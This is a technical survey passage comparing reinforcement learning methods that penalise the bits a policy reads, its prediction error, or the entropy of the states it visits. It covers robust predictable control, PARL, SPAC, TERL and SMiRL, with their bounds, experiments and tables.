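Eysenbach and colleagues' driving tests show the same pattern in a trained network. In the first test, the agent drove on a two-way road with other cars and could overtake them in the oncoming lane. It earned reward for speed and lost 50 units if it crashed. Policies allowed fewer bits overtook fewer cars. In the second test, the agent had to stay in its lane, and the reward strongly favoured covering more distance. The policy used more bits whenever another car was within 15 metres, and a policy limited to 0.1 bits kept a following distance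 of more than 30 metres.

In both driving tasks, the other cars mattered to the agent's decisions because a collision reduced its reward. The results therefore show that the agent avoids situations it would have to watch closely, but not that it avoids unpredictability in general. Testing the more general claim would require erratic traffic that the agent never has to react to, such as cars on a parallel road behind a barrier.

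All these agents could reduce their penalty only by going elsewhere or looking less. An agent able to widen the narrow door would have had the same reason to do so as the agent in the matching task had to clip the lamp.

### What the 2021 experiments measured

The main comparison covered four simulated robot tasks with direct access to the robot's state and two with camera images. Eysenbach and colleagues gave each method the same allowance of bits and compared the reward it earned. They trained each agent for 3 million steps and repeated every run with five random seeds. On Walker, a two-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, the results at 0.3 bits per observation were:

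| Method | Prior | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Robust predictable control | Predicted from the last code and action | 3,562 |
| Bottleneck with a recurrent network | Fixed, but the network has memory | 1,978 |
| Bottleneck, with or without the cost in the reward | Fixed | about 530 |

The last row compares two versions of the fixed-prior bottleneck. In one, the information penalty affected only the encoder. In the other, it also entered the reward, which gave the agent a reason to seek out states that needed fewer bits. The two did about equally badly on Walker, so being able to change which states it visited did not help the agent much while it was still penalised in full for information it could have predicted.

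However, part of the gap comes from how the bits are counted. Under a fixed prior, the count includes predictable information as well as new information, so 0.3 bits under a fixed prior contains less new information about the world than 0.3 bits under a predicted one. The result shows that a predicted prior works better for a given number of counted bits, which is a weaker conclusion than that the agent does more with the same knowledge.

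A walking robot needed many more bits each time a foot touched the ground, and with a compressed policy it took longer strides, so its feet touched down less often. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an agent with a limit of 10 bits used 10 of the 50 numbers in its code, and one with a limit of 0.3 bits used two. The agent used more bits for observations that made a larger difference to its future reward.

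Further tests changed the conditions after training. In the first, the researchers deleted each observation with some probability, though none of the agents had trained with missing observations. Robust predictable control filled each gap with the code its model predicted. The rival methods included policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, paired with separately trained models that could also fill gaps. All the methods did about equally well when no observations were missing, but robust predictable control earned more reward when a large share were missing.

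The next tests used Ant, a four-legged robot, and an adversary that searched for the most harmful small change. When the adversary disturbed the robot's physical state, the compressed policy, at 0.3 bits, lost less expected return than the uncompressed one. Agents that used 3 bits or more could end up on their backs. When the adversary instead altered the robot's observations at every step of an episode, policies that used fewer bits got higher returns. Compressed policies also coped better with a heavier body and a more slippery floor. The researchers changed mass and friction more than earlier studies had, because ordinary reinforcement learning could already handle the smaller changes.

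A policy that hardly uses its observations should lose less performance when they are missing or altered, so the results in those tests are close to what the method's design implies. Robustness to a heavier body is more surprising, since the agent might need feedback to detect the extra weight. Eysenbach and colleagues do not claim that compression is the best way to make a policy robust, and they did not compare it with methods designed for robustness in these tests.

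### How much an agent can lose by not looking

An agent acts in open loop if it stops looking at the world and follows its own predictions. A policy that reads no bits loses nothing when it goes open loop, and one that reads few bits should lose little. Eysenbach and colleagues turn this into a bound:

loss of return in open loop ≤ R_max √(C/2)

where R_max is the highest return any episode can bring. The proof compares the odds of every possible episode with and without observations. The world and the action rule are the same in both cases, and the only difference is that one agent draws its codes from the encoder and the other from the model. The divergence between the two sets of episodes is therefore the total information cost, which is at most C. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts a small divergence into a small difference in probabilities, and so into a small difference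 in average return.

The formula assumes that returns are never negative and measures C in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). If C is 0.02 nats for the whole episode, the agent loses at most 10% of R_max by acting without observations. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 100% of R_max and is vacuous, because an agent with non-negative returns cannot lose more than that.

Two nats is very little for an episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average, so two nats is 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits, per step. The Walker policy with 0.3 bits per observation uses about 30 bits per episode, or 20.8 nats, and the bound allows a loss of 3.2 times R_max. Even for the HalfCheetah policy in the test with missing observations, which had a limit of 0.1 bits, the bound is 1.9 times R_max. The bound therefore doesn't explain the robustness these agents showed in experiments.

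A companion result is that replacing the reward in the training objective with its logarithm gives a lower bound on a quantity that rises with the open-loop return. Training on that version therefore raises the minimum return guaranteed to an agent that acts without looking. The codes do seem to work as compressed plans. After training an agent to push an object to a goal, the researchers fixed its model and policy and searched for one or two codes that would solve a new task. The agent then followed each code for 75 or 100 steps without looking again. On three new tasks this was much faster than learning from scratch, although on the hardest, which included a wall, learning from scratch eventually did better.

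The paper also offers a bound on generalisation. It describes each possible environment by b random bits, and puts the chance that a policy's return in one environment differs from its average return by more than ε at no more than

(C + 1)/(2bε² − 1)

As printed, the formula needs a further assumption. In an environment whose first random bit sets the return to 0 or 1, whatever the agent does, a policy that reads no bits has an average return of 0.5, and every actual return differs from that average by 0.5. With b = 1,000 and ε = 0.4, the formula gives a 0.3% chance of such a difference. This counterexample, too, has no published source. The formula comes from a theorem about learners that average over many independent samples, and it should hold only where the return averages over the random bits similarly.

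### Prices and hard limits since 2021

These results are from 2021 and were obtained on simulated robots with small networks. Researchers have since put information limits into larger systems, where a penalty per bit has had mixed results.

The least favourable evidence comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*. They trained a small network to control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Cutting each camera view from 256 units of visual information to 48 raised the network's average success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 83.2% to 97.0%. Adding a variational bottleneck with a fixed prior lowered it to 75.9%. On the tasks where only the instruction reveals the goal, success fell from 95.8% to 33.0%.

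Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the fixed prior, which pulls every unit towards the same distribution regardless of what the instruction requires. To check this, they swapped the instruction while keeping the image fixed. The visual code changed by 49.7% without the bottleneck and by 13.6% with it. The hard limit of 48 units instead let the network learn which details to keep. The study did not try a predicted prior. Its robots learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, so during training they could not seek out states that needed fewer bits. The result therefore applies only to the encoder.

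*Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) studies robots that improve by reinforcement learning, and compares a bottleneck with noise and a penalty to one of the same shape with neither. The noise and penalty helped on some tasks but not others, while a compact code seemed useful either way.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, also use a hard limit. Their objective resembles the penalty in robust predictable control, because both compare two probabilities for the next code. One comes from a model that uses only the present code and action, and the other from a model that uses the whole history. Neither model is given the next observation, so both assign the same low probability to an event that nobody could have foreseen, and the event adds no penalty. The agent is penalised only if its code has dropped past information that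 would have helped predict the next code.

That objective does not penalise a code for holding too much. Freed and colleagues rely on the code's limited capacity to discard distractions, and they set that capacity by fixing the code's size and noise. Their agents earned the highest average return of the methods compared on a set of control tasks with distracting video backgrounds. The agents learned to ignore an unpredictable background without a penalty on bits, but the objective also gave them no reason to avoid unpredictable events.

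Predicting codes has become common in agents that learn a model of their world. *JEDI* (2026) shows that the loss term for predicting the next code can be read as part of a variational bottleneck, and notes that many such agents use a similar term. When this term trains only the model, it shapes what the agent represents. It gives the agent a reason to change where it goes only if it is also part of the reward, as in robust predictable control.

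### What the agent gives up

Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is lower reward on the training task, which they think is probably unavoidable. Later comparisons also found lower reward. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) re-ran the method on six locomotion tasks. On five of them, its average score was lower than that of soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm it builds on.

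Wu and Sims tested the benefits of penalising the bits a policy reads. They trained agents on small grid worlds and changed the layout of the hazards every 100 episodes, through 20 layouts. Agents with a higher penalty per bit lost less reward right after each change, since their habits depended less on the details of the old layout. But by the end of each 100-episode block, they earned less reward than agents with little or no penalty. A high penalty therefore suits an environment that changes faster than the agent can learn. Under a high penalty, the agents mostly followed a common habit and kept specific responses, which use more bits, for places such as the edge of a cliff.

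The other limitation Eysenbach and colleagues name is exploration. The states from which an agent could learn most may be the hardest to compress, so a penalty on bits can keep the agent away from them. The researchers suggest gathering as much information as possible while exploring and limiting its use only when improving the policy. An agent trained that way would seek out unpredictable places first and learn to do without them later. With the same penalty throughout training, it might never find out that a busy road leads somewhere worthwhile.

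## Penalising prediction error

The prediction-error penalty is the log-loss, −log q(next state | past), where q is the model's predicted distribution. If the state includes an erratic lamp, the agent is penalised for the model's errors in predicting the lamp, even if the agent never reacts to it. A penalty on the information its policy uses would not penalise the agent for a lamp it ignores.

### Noise and model error

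Average prediction error is the sum of noise (the entropy rate) and model error (the divergence of the model from the truth). For the knocked lamp, the noise is 0.469 bits a step, and a beginner's model that treats every step as a coin flip adds 0.531 bits of model error. Learning removes only the model error, so the agent has to go elsewhere or change the lamp to lower the noise.

An agent can also lower model error by going elsewhere, but it may choose a worse place because the penalty favours familiar places as well as regular ones. Suppose one room holds the knocked lamp, which the model already knows, and the next holds a lamp on a timer, which the model has never seen. If the model needs 100 steps to learn the timer, the agent loses about 1 bit a step during those steps and nothing afterwards. With the noisy knocked lamp, it loses 0.469 bits a step for ever. The timer room becomes the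 better choice after 213 steps, so an agent that plans less far ahead stays with the knocked lamp.

As with the timer lamp, the policy isn't penalised for changes the model predicts. A walking robot therefore receives a small penalty for a steady stride and a large one for a stumble. The penalty gives it no reason to stop a train that runs on schedule, but may give it a reason to stop one that arrives at random times. If the designer leaves the time out of the state, however, the model may not be able to predict the scheduled train either.

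### The entropy rate as a running cost

Jarne Ornia and colleagues set out to penalise the noise alone. Their method, Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL), maximises

discounted reward − k × entropy rate

where k sets the strength of the penalty. They assume that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each state x then has a "local entropy", which is the entropy of the next state when the agent follows its policy from x. The entropy rate is the long-run average of the local entropies along the agent's path. This turns a property of whole trajectories into an average cost, and reinforcement learning already has methods for reducing average costs.

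One difficulty remains. Those methods need a cost for each action in each state, while local entropy depends on the policy's whole mix of actions. Suppose a robot at a junction flips a coin to decide between left and right, and always ends up where it meant to go. The local entropy is 1 bit, but neither action is unpredictable by itself. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace local entropy with a surrogate that does not depend on the policy:

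s(x, u) = entropy of the next state after action u in state x

At the junction, s is zero for both actions. In general, the average surrogate never exceeds the local entropy, and the two are equal if the policy is deterministic. By the definition of mutual information, the gap between them is the information that the action carries about the next state, given the present state. The surrogate thus omits the unpredictability due to the agent's own random choices and keeps the part due to the world.

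The main theorem shows that nothing is lost by this if the aim is only to minimise the entropy rate. A standard result on average costs guarantees that some deterministic policy π* minimises the average surrogate. For any other policy π,

entropy rate of π ≥ average surrogate of π ≥ average surrogate of π* = entropy rate of π*

So π* also has the lowest possible entropy rate. The argument works only for minimising. A policy that maximises the surrogate need not maximise the entropy rate, because it may leave out the unpredictability the agent could add by acting at random.

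Once reward enters the objective, the surrogate and the true entropy rate can favour different policies. Suppose two routes are equally fast and neither has any noise. The surrogate does not penalise an agent that keeps choosing between them at random, whereas the true entropy rate favours settling on one, which makes the agent's path easier to forecast. Jarne Ornia and colleagues defend the surrogate partly because it does not directly discourage exploration.

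Using a long-run average also affects the agent's incentive to change the world. A finite period of disorder doesn't change the average, so an agent could go through any amount of disorder to install a clip on the lamp and lose only reward. The proofs don't cover a clip that stays on permanently, because they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy. Training in episodes avoids the problem in practice, because each new episode resets the lamp.

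### How PARL trains an agent

PARL can be added to most reinforcement learning algorithms. The main version uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. One round of training has five steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy and records a trajectory.
2. The algorithm trains a model on the recorded transitions.
3. It uses the model to estimate the surrogate at each step, and takes the average as its estimate of the entropy rate.
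4. It estimates how much unpredictability each action leads to, now and later.
5. It updates the policy to raise the reward and lower the unpredictability, with k as the weight between them.

The fourth step uses a second critic, which estimates for each state how much noise lies ahead compared with the average. Suppose the average is 0.5 bits a step, and an action has a surrogate of 0.2 bits but leads to a state with 0.6 bits more total expected noise ahead than the current one. The action scores 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.3 bits worse than average, so training discourages it even though its immediate result is easy to predict.

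An inaccurate model gives inaccurate entropy estimates. Jarne Ornia and colleagues bound the error for a model whose probability for any event is off by at most ε (a total variation distance of at most ε). By one version of the bound, with 1,000 possible states and ε = 0.01, the estimated entropy can be wrong by up to 0.18 bits a step, which is more than a third of the noise in the knocked lamp.

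For robots with continuous states, the method makes a further simplification. It assumes that the next state follows a normal distribution around a mean, and trains a network to predict only that mean. The entropy of a normal distribution rises with the log of its variance, so the algorithm takes the average squared error of the prediction as the variance. But

average squared error = variance of the next state + (error in the predicted mean)²

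so the model error comes back in. In theory PARL penalises only noise, but in practice it penalises prediction error, and an agent could lower its penalty by staying where its model is good. Two features of the training should limit this. The model gets some practice on random behaviour before the agent starts to learn, and the agent can train for a while on reward alone before the penalty begins.

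The normal distribution also makes the size of a surprise matter. An obstacle that jumps one square left or right at random has a variance of 1, and one that jumps ten squares has a variance of 100, although the true uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases.

The log caused trouble as well. If a transition is perfectly predictable, its variance is zero and the log is minus infinity, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues found it more stable to penalise the variance itself. They justify this by noting that the log rises whenever the variance does. That is true of a single transition but not of an average over several. Compare a policy whose variance is always 1 with one whose variance alternates between 0.01 and 3. The second has the higher average variance, 1.5 against 1, but the lower average log, −1.75 against 0. A penalty on variance favours the first policy, and a penalty on entropy favours the second.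 (This example has no published source.)

### Obstacles, slippery floors and traffic

Two small grid worlds show how the penalty changes an agent's choices. In the first, obstacles move at random between the agent and its goal, and a switch turns them off. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, or 0.95 if it has used the switch, and loses 1 for a collision. Ordinary PPO agents left the obstacles on and dodged them, but PARL agents consistently turned them off. In the second world, part of the floor is slippery, and an agent that steps on it has a 35% chance of spinning round. PPO agents crossed it, while PARL agents took the dry path around it. In both worlds, the PARL agents earned nearly as much reward as the PPO agents.

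The first agent stabilised its surroundings and the second avoided an unpredictable part of its own. Neither result shows that a bits penalty would have led to different behaviour, because the obstacles and the slippery floor both mattered to the task. The two penalties would give different incentives if the obstacles were moving behind a glass wall, where they couldn't affect the task. PARL would still give the agent a reason to give up 0.05 reward to use the switch, as long as its observations included the obstacles' positions, but a bits penalty would not.

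Jarne Ornia and colleagues also trained agents to drive in two simulated settings, a busy highway and a roundabout:

| Road | Agent | Reward | Episode length | Average speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | PPO | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Highway | PARL, k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| Highway | PARL, k = 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.60 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| Roundabout | PPO | 29.26 | 32.92 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
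| Roundabout | PARL, k = 0.1 | 28.86 | 32.98 | 2.65 | −0.28 |
| Roundabout | PARL, k = 0.5 | 17.99 | 23.45 | 3.75 | −2.13 |

(The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, so only the differences between rows matter.)

On the highway, the penalised agents slowed by about a tenth and avoided risky overtaking. Doubling k again, to 1, changed almost nothing, and the average speed was 5.05. The agents earned less reward per step than PPO, about 0.71 against 0.77, but their episodes lasted longer, so their total reward was higher.

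In the roundabout, a light penalty made little difference, and a heavier one made the agent drive a third faster than PPO. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say the agent hurries to leave the roundabout because it is the main source of complexity, which fits the large fall in entropy rate. But the agent also earned nearly 40% less reward than PPO, and its episodes were shorter and varied far more in length. More frequent crashes would have the same effects, and the table doesn't report crashes. Whatever the explanation, the same penalty made this agent less cautious and the other more cautious, depending on where the traffic was easiest to predict.

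The highway agents behaved much like the drivers that Eysenbach and colleagues trained in the same simulator with a limit on bits. Those drivers overtook less and stayed further behind other cars. The roundabout would be a better place to compare the two penalties, because a bits penalty gives an agent no reason to hurry away from cars it can safely ignore.

### PARL against robust predictable control

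An appendix to the PARL paper compares the two methods directly on three simulated robots. Both versions build on soft actor-critic (SAC), and the researchers trained five agents for each setting. Each cell gives the reward, then the entropy rate:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL, k = 1 | 6,173 / −0.70 | 11,134 / −0.02 | 1,557 / −4.28 |
| PARL, k = 0.5 | 5,236 / −0.27 | 11,015 / 0.07 | 2,645 / −3.69 |
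| Robust predictable control, 2 bits | 2,085 / 1.81 | 5,105 / 2.94 | 2,667 / 0.98 |
| Robust predictable control, 5 bits | 5,640 / 1.92 | 6,004 / 2.55 | 2,457 / 1.19 |

PARL had a much lower entropy rate on every robot, as expected, since it is the only method that aims to lower it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore call the comparison "merely qualitative". They add that simpler policies do have lower entropy rates, but the table only weakly supports this. Cutting the allowance from 5 bits to 2 lowered the entropy rate slightly on Ant and Hopper and raised it on HalfCheetah. On Ant and HalfCheetah, but not on Hopper, both versions were more predictable than an older algorithm with no limit on bits.

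The set-up limits the comparison further. To make the two prediction models equivalent, the researchers gave robust predictable control an encoder that passes the state through unchanged. The penalty in that method is the prediction error for the next code minus the entropy of the encoder. If the code is the state itself and the encoder's noise is fixed, the second term is constant, leaving only the prediction error for the whole next state. The agent can then no longer save bits by leaving information out of its code. The version of robust predictable control in this table may therefore be closer to another prediction-error penalty than to the bits penalty that Eysenbach and colleagues designed.

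### Predictable actions

PARL measures whether an onlooker could predict what happens next, whereas other methods measure whether one could predict what the agent does next. The results can differ, as with the agent that toggles the knocked lamp back, because its presses are as irregular as the knocks.

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, reward agents for sequences of actions that are easy to predict or compress. In one version, called SPAC, a network predicts each action from the last few actions, and the agent pays

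log π(action | state) − log φ(action | recent actions)

where π is the policy and φ is the prediction network. In the other, LZ-SAC, an ordinary file-compression program takes the place of the network. The agent pays for the extra length that each new action adds to the compressed record. The program's rules never change, whereas in SPAC the network and the policy keep adjusting to each other, which can make learning harder.

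A navigation task shows how compressing single actions differs from compressing sequences. The shortest path to the goal alternates between up and right. Agents trained with MIRACLE, an earlier method that compares each action only with how often the agent takes it overall, preferred to go up first and then right. Agents trained to compress sequences took the alternating path, because the alternation is easy to predict.

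Although its designers describe it in terms of simple actions, SPAC's penalty is a bits penalty. Suppose φ remembers all earlier actions. The average penalty is then

H(action | earlier actions) − H(action | state) + model error of φ

and the first two terms are the sequence count. Saanum and colleagues describe the penalty as an upper bound on the mutual information between states and actions. That is right for the sequence count but not for the per-observation count, as the timer lamp's scores of 0 and 1 show. (The decomposition has no published source.)

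Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning (TERL), by You and colleagues, looks similar but has a different effect on the bits read. It penalises

H(actions | codes)

the entropy of the actions when the sequence of state codes is known. You and colleagues describe this as the number of bits needed to describe what the agent does after one has seen the states. But by the definition of mutual information,

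I(actions; codes) = H(actions) − H(actions | codes)

so if the variety of actions stays the same, lowering TERL's penalty raises the number of bits read. Take the agent that presses a button to match a fair lamp and errs one time in ten. It reads 0.531 bits a step, and 0.469 bits of randomness remain in its presses. TERL would push the errors towards zero, at which point the agent reads a full bit. A bits penalty would push it towards more errors. Both methods "save bits", but one saves on describing the actions and the other on looking at the lamp.

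The two methods also treat randomness differently. If a poker player flips a coin to decide whether to bluff, TERL penalises each flip, and You and colleagues name poker as a game for which their method is a poor choice. A bits penalty does not penalise the flips, because they carry no information about the cards.

TERL's penalty is zero for any deterministic policy that acts on the codes, however erratic the actions look, because each code determines the action. If computed exactly, the penalty therefore gives the agent no incentive to walk with a regular gait or to calm its surroundings. In practice, You et al. estimate it with a network that predicts each action from the previous action and the codes before and after it. The estimate equals the true entropy plus the network's model error. With a deterministic policy, the estimated penalty consists only of model error, so any push towards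 regular behaviour comes from the network's failure to predict actions accurately.

The network also receives the code of the state that follows the action, so it measures how well one can explain an action after seeing its result. This is easier than predicting the action in advance, which is what a person standing next to a robot needs to do.

### What the action penalties achieved

Saanum and colleagues tested their agents on eight simulated control tasks, with a million training steps and five random seeds. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC on most tasks and did at least as well on the rest. SPAC led on two tasks but earned only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return on hopping, running and walking. It had simplified its behaviour by holding some joints still and moving others back and forth between two extremes. SPAC earned the most reward per bit of action entropy on five tasks, and LZ-SAC did on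 the other three.

With noisy observations, LZ-SAC still earned the most reward on average, but it had also earned the most without noise. Its return fell to 28% of its noise-free level and SAC's fell to 30%, so the lead does not by itself show that LZ-SAC was less sensitive to noise.

You and colleagues compared TERL with LZ-SAC, SAC and robust predictable control on six tasks, using 20 seeds for each. They ran robust predictable control both in its original code and in a version rewritten to share a code base with the other methods. The average scores were:

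| Task | TERL | Robust predictable control (rewritten) | Robust predictable control (original) | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 137 | 26 | 34 | 5 | 85 |
| Hopper Stand | 920 | 568 | 476 | 593 | 683 |
| Walker Walk | 972 | 940 | 951 | 939 | 962 |
| Cheetah Run | 842 | 772 | 636 | 787 | 811 |
| Humanoid Walk | 479 | 53 | 2 | 1 | 317 |
| Quadruped Walk | 918 | 842 | 598 | 595 | 738 |

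TERL had the highest average on every task. Its gaits also looked more regular, and its recorded states and actions had the smallest average size after file compression.

The cause of this advantage is less clear. The weight on TERL's penalty was 0.00001 on every task except Walker Walk, where it was 0.0001. At the lower weight, if the network assigns one action a probability a million times lower than another's, the penalty for that action is larger by only 0.00014 units of reward, in tasks where most steps can earn up to 1. SAC's own bonus for random actions, which TERL keeps, starts with a weight of 0.1. A penalty this small can hardly make an agent give up reward to be more predictable. On Walker Walk, raising the weight tenfold from the value used in the main comparison shrank the compressed files by only 2%, and raising it a hundredfold halved them. The prediction task also helps to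 train TERL's encoder, and better codes may account for part of the gain.

TERL has less of an advantage over robust predictable control in robustness than in reward. When the robot's mass was increased by half, TERL kept 80.3% of its normal reward and robust predictable control kept 78.7%. These shares differed by at most 2.5 percentage points across all the changes to mass, actions and observations, and robust predictable control kept slightly more under the strongest noise. TERL still earned much more reward under most of these disturbances, mainly because it earned more without them.

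### Whether a bits penalty costs more reward

You et al. object that limiting the information an agent takes from states makes it perform worse. The scores they report for robust predictable control mostly support this, and Eysenbach et al. concede the point. If the best policy needs more bits than the limit allows, the agent must earn less reward.

How much robust predictable control reduces reward depends on its information limit, but the TERL comparison shows only one result per task for each version of the method. In the PARL appendix, raising the limit on Ant from 2 bits to 5 increased the reward from 2,085 to 5,640, above PARL's reward at k = 0.5. On Hopper, the 2-bit agent did as well as the better PARL agent.

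LZ-SAC scored below SAC on all six tasks in the TERL comparison, but it matched or beat SAC on all eight tasks in the tests by Saanum and colleagues. The two sets of tasks differed, but both included hopping, walking and running robots. The reversal suggests that implementation and tuning can matter as much as the choice of penalty.

A penalty cannot raise the best reward an agent could earn, but it can raise what the agent earns after a million steps. When a penalised agent beats SAC, SAC has not yet found the best policy, and the penalty has helped the search. A bits penalty might also help on some tasks, as it may have done on Quadruped Walk, where a rewritten version of robust predictable control beat SAC.

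Penalties on prediction error also reduce reward once they are strong enough to change behaviour. In another PARL experiment, with PPO, the heaviest penalty cut Ant's reward from 3,014 to 1,218. The robot stayed upright for longer and its entropy rate fell steeply, so it probably earned less because it moved less. Standing still makes a robot predictable, but usually stops it from doing its job.

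## Penalising the entropy of visited states

A robot that stands still also does well under a state-entropy penalty, because it keeps visiting the same state. The penalty is H(d_π), the entropy of the visit distribution d_π. The agent isn't given this distribution, so it has to estimate it from a record of the states it has visited. The behaviour the penalty favours depends on what goes into that record.

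### A reward for familiar states

The best-known method is SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The agents that Berseth and colleagues train with it keep a record of the current episode only. Each step has four parts:

1. The agent fits a density p_θ, a simple probability distribution with parameters θ, to the states it has visited so far in the episode.
2. It takes an action, and the world moves to a new state s'.
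3. It receives the reward log p_θ(s').
4. It adds s' to the record.

The reward is minus the surprise of the new state, so it is high when the state is familiar. In Tetris, for example, θ holds one number for each cell of the board, the fraction of steps on which a block has filled it. If a cell has been full 90% of the time, the agent loses 0.15 bits when the cell is full again and 3.32 bits when it is empty. The reward is minus the sum of these losses over all the cells. When the episode ends, the agent discards the record and starts a new record.

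The average surprise under a fixed density is a cross-entropy, which is never lower than the true entropy. Write d_t for the distribution of the state at step t over many episodes. Then

H(d_t) ≤ average of −log p_θ(s_t)

Berseth and colleagues sum this over the steps of an episode and conclude that maximising the reward lowers an upper bound on the agent's total state entropy.

In *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, Berseth (2020) describes two ways to earn the reward. The agent can go to states that are already familiar, or to states that will change its record so that later states are familiar. The second way can make a shelter worth reaching even if the agent has never been inside one.

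Suppose the weather outside takes one of four forms at each step, with equal probability, and there is a hut where every step looks the same. The agent's density starts with one imaginary visit to each of the five possible states, so that no state has zero probability. After ten steps outside, the probability of "inside" is 1/15, so the first step into the hut has a surprise of 3.9 bits. The fifth has a surprise of 1.9 bits, just below the weather's entropy of 2 bits. Over 90 steps in the hut, the total surprise is 56 bits. Another 90 steps outside would have totalled at least 180 bits on average.

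### Why the agent needs to see its own record

In SMiRL, the reward for a state changes with the agent's history, because the hut is unfamiliar on the first visit and familiar by the fiftieth. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state and action contain all the information relevant to the reward and the next state. Berseth and colleagues therefore enlarge the state to (s, θ, t), where θ is the density's parameters and t is the number of steps so far. The step count matters because one visit can change a recorded fraction by up to a tenth after nine steps, but by no more than a thousandth after 999. Given all three, the agent can learn over many episodes how its actions will change its record of visited states.

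Agents that try to maximise the variety of states within an episode also need memory. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, describe an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. If it can't remember where it has been, the best it can do is choose a room at random each time it returns to the middle, so in half of all episodes it explores the same room twice. An agent with memory visits one room and then the other. Mutti and colleagues prove that this objective requires memory in general and that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

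An agent that minimises variety needs its record of visited states for the opposite reason, to return to them. If something pushes it into a corridor between two equally quiet rooms, it should go back to the room it came from.

### Two readings of state entropy

The phrase "the entropy of the states an agent visits" has at least two meanings, and they can disagree completely.

On the per-step reading, entropy measures how much the state at a given step varies across episodes. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) defines visits this way, with a separate distribution for each step. On the within-episode reading, entropy measures how much the state varies across the steps of a single episode.

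Four lamps show the difference. The timer lamp here always starts on, and the set-once lamp comes on or stays off for the whole episode, depending on a coin flip at the start. In bits, averaged over a long episode:

| Lamp | Per-step reading | Within-episode reading |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 0 | 0 |
| Timer with a known start | 0 | 1 |
| Set once | 1 | 0 |
| Coin flip at every step | 1 | 1 |

The timer lamp is on for half of every episode, but its per-step entropy is zero because the step number determines its state. The set-once lamp never changes during an episode, but it is on in half the episodes and off in the other half.

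A third method pools the steps of all episodes into a single distribution. The timer and the set-once lamp then both score 1 bit. Pooling never gives a lower entropy than either of the other two methods, because the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its components. Mutti and colleagues use this fact to compare a single episode with the pool.

Measuring entropy over visits pooled across episodes, rather than within each episode, can change what an agent does. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent in one of two possible worlds chooses once between a test and a random move. The test takes it to the end state that identifies its world, while the random move takes it to either end state with equal odds, and it stays in whichever state it reaches. An agent that maximises pooled entropy picks the random move, and so learns nothing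 about which world it is in. Within any one episode, however, the two options produce equally varied visits.

### What SMiRL's reward measures

Berseth and colleagues state their bound for the per-step reading, but their reward matches the within-episode reading, because the agent fits its density to the current episode. An early version of their paper defined the goal as the sum of the rewards in an episode, without the bound. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, instead treat SMiRL's density as a model of the pooled distribution. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, prove a bound for a pooled distribution of observations.

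The lamps show what the reward does in practice. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the density again starts with one imaginary visit to each state:

| Lamp | Sum of per-step entropies | Total surprise in SMiRL |
|---|---|---|
| Timer with a known start | 0 bits | 103 bits |
| Set once | 100 bits | 6.7 bits |

The timer is consistent with the published bound, but the bound is too loose to be informative about the penalty. The set-once lamp contradicts the bound, since 6.7 is less than 100. The bound holds for a density chosen without knowledge of the episode, but SMiRL's density already depends on the result of the coin flip.

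A different bound does hold for these lamps. The total surprise is always at least 100 times the entropy of the episode's own visit frequencies, and at most 6.7 bits more, because the agent's model has to learn those frequencies during the episode. SMiRL therefore rewards an agent for replacing the timer with a clip, whether the lamp ends up on or off. The calculation of this bound and the counterexample have no published source.

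The penalty also depends on the type of density used. For images of a board, SMiRL treats every cell as independent. If two lamps always match and each is on half the time, their true entropy is 1 bit, but the penalty counts 2. For continuous states such as joint angles, SMiRL fits a separate normal distribution to each number. The penalty then depends on the size of changes, as in PARL, so an agent can lower it by making smaller or fewer movements.

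### What SMiRL agents learned to do

Berseth and colleagues tested the method in simulated worlds where trouble arrives whatever the agent does. In these tests, the agents received no reward for the task itself:

| Task | What disturbs the agent | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, on a board of 4 by 10 cells | New pieces keep filling the board | To clear rows |
| TakeCover, a scene from the shooting game Doom | Enemies throw fireballs | To dodge |
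| Haunted house | Enemies chase the agent | To find a door to a safe room |
| Cliff | The robot starts at the edge, moving forward at 1 metre per second | To brace itself |
| Treadmill | The floor carries the robot backwards at the same speed | To hop forward |
| Pedestal | Random pushes and flying boxes | To keep its balance |

In Tetris, after 2,000 rounds of training, the agent played 100-step episodes without losing, on a par with an agent trained on the game's own reward. In TakeCover, it took almost as little damage as an agent trained to avoid damage. Both comparisons used five random seeds. The last three tasks use a simulated humanoid robot, and their tests used three seeds.

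The main baselines were two curiosity methods, ICM and random network distillation (RND). ICM rewards the agent for the prediction error of a learned model, and RND rewards it for reaching states where one network has not yet learned to copy the outputs of another. Both kept producing new patterns of blocks in Tetris, and their scores fell over time. On the humanoid tasks, curiosity made the robot jump off the cliff and roll on the treadmill.

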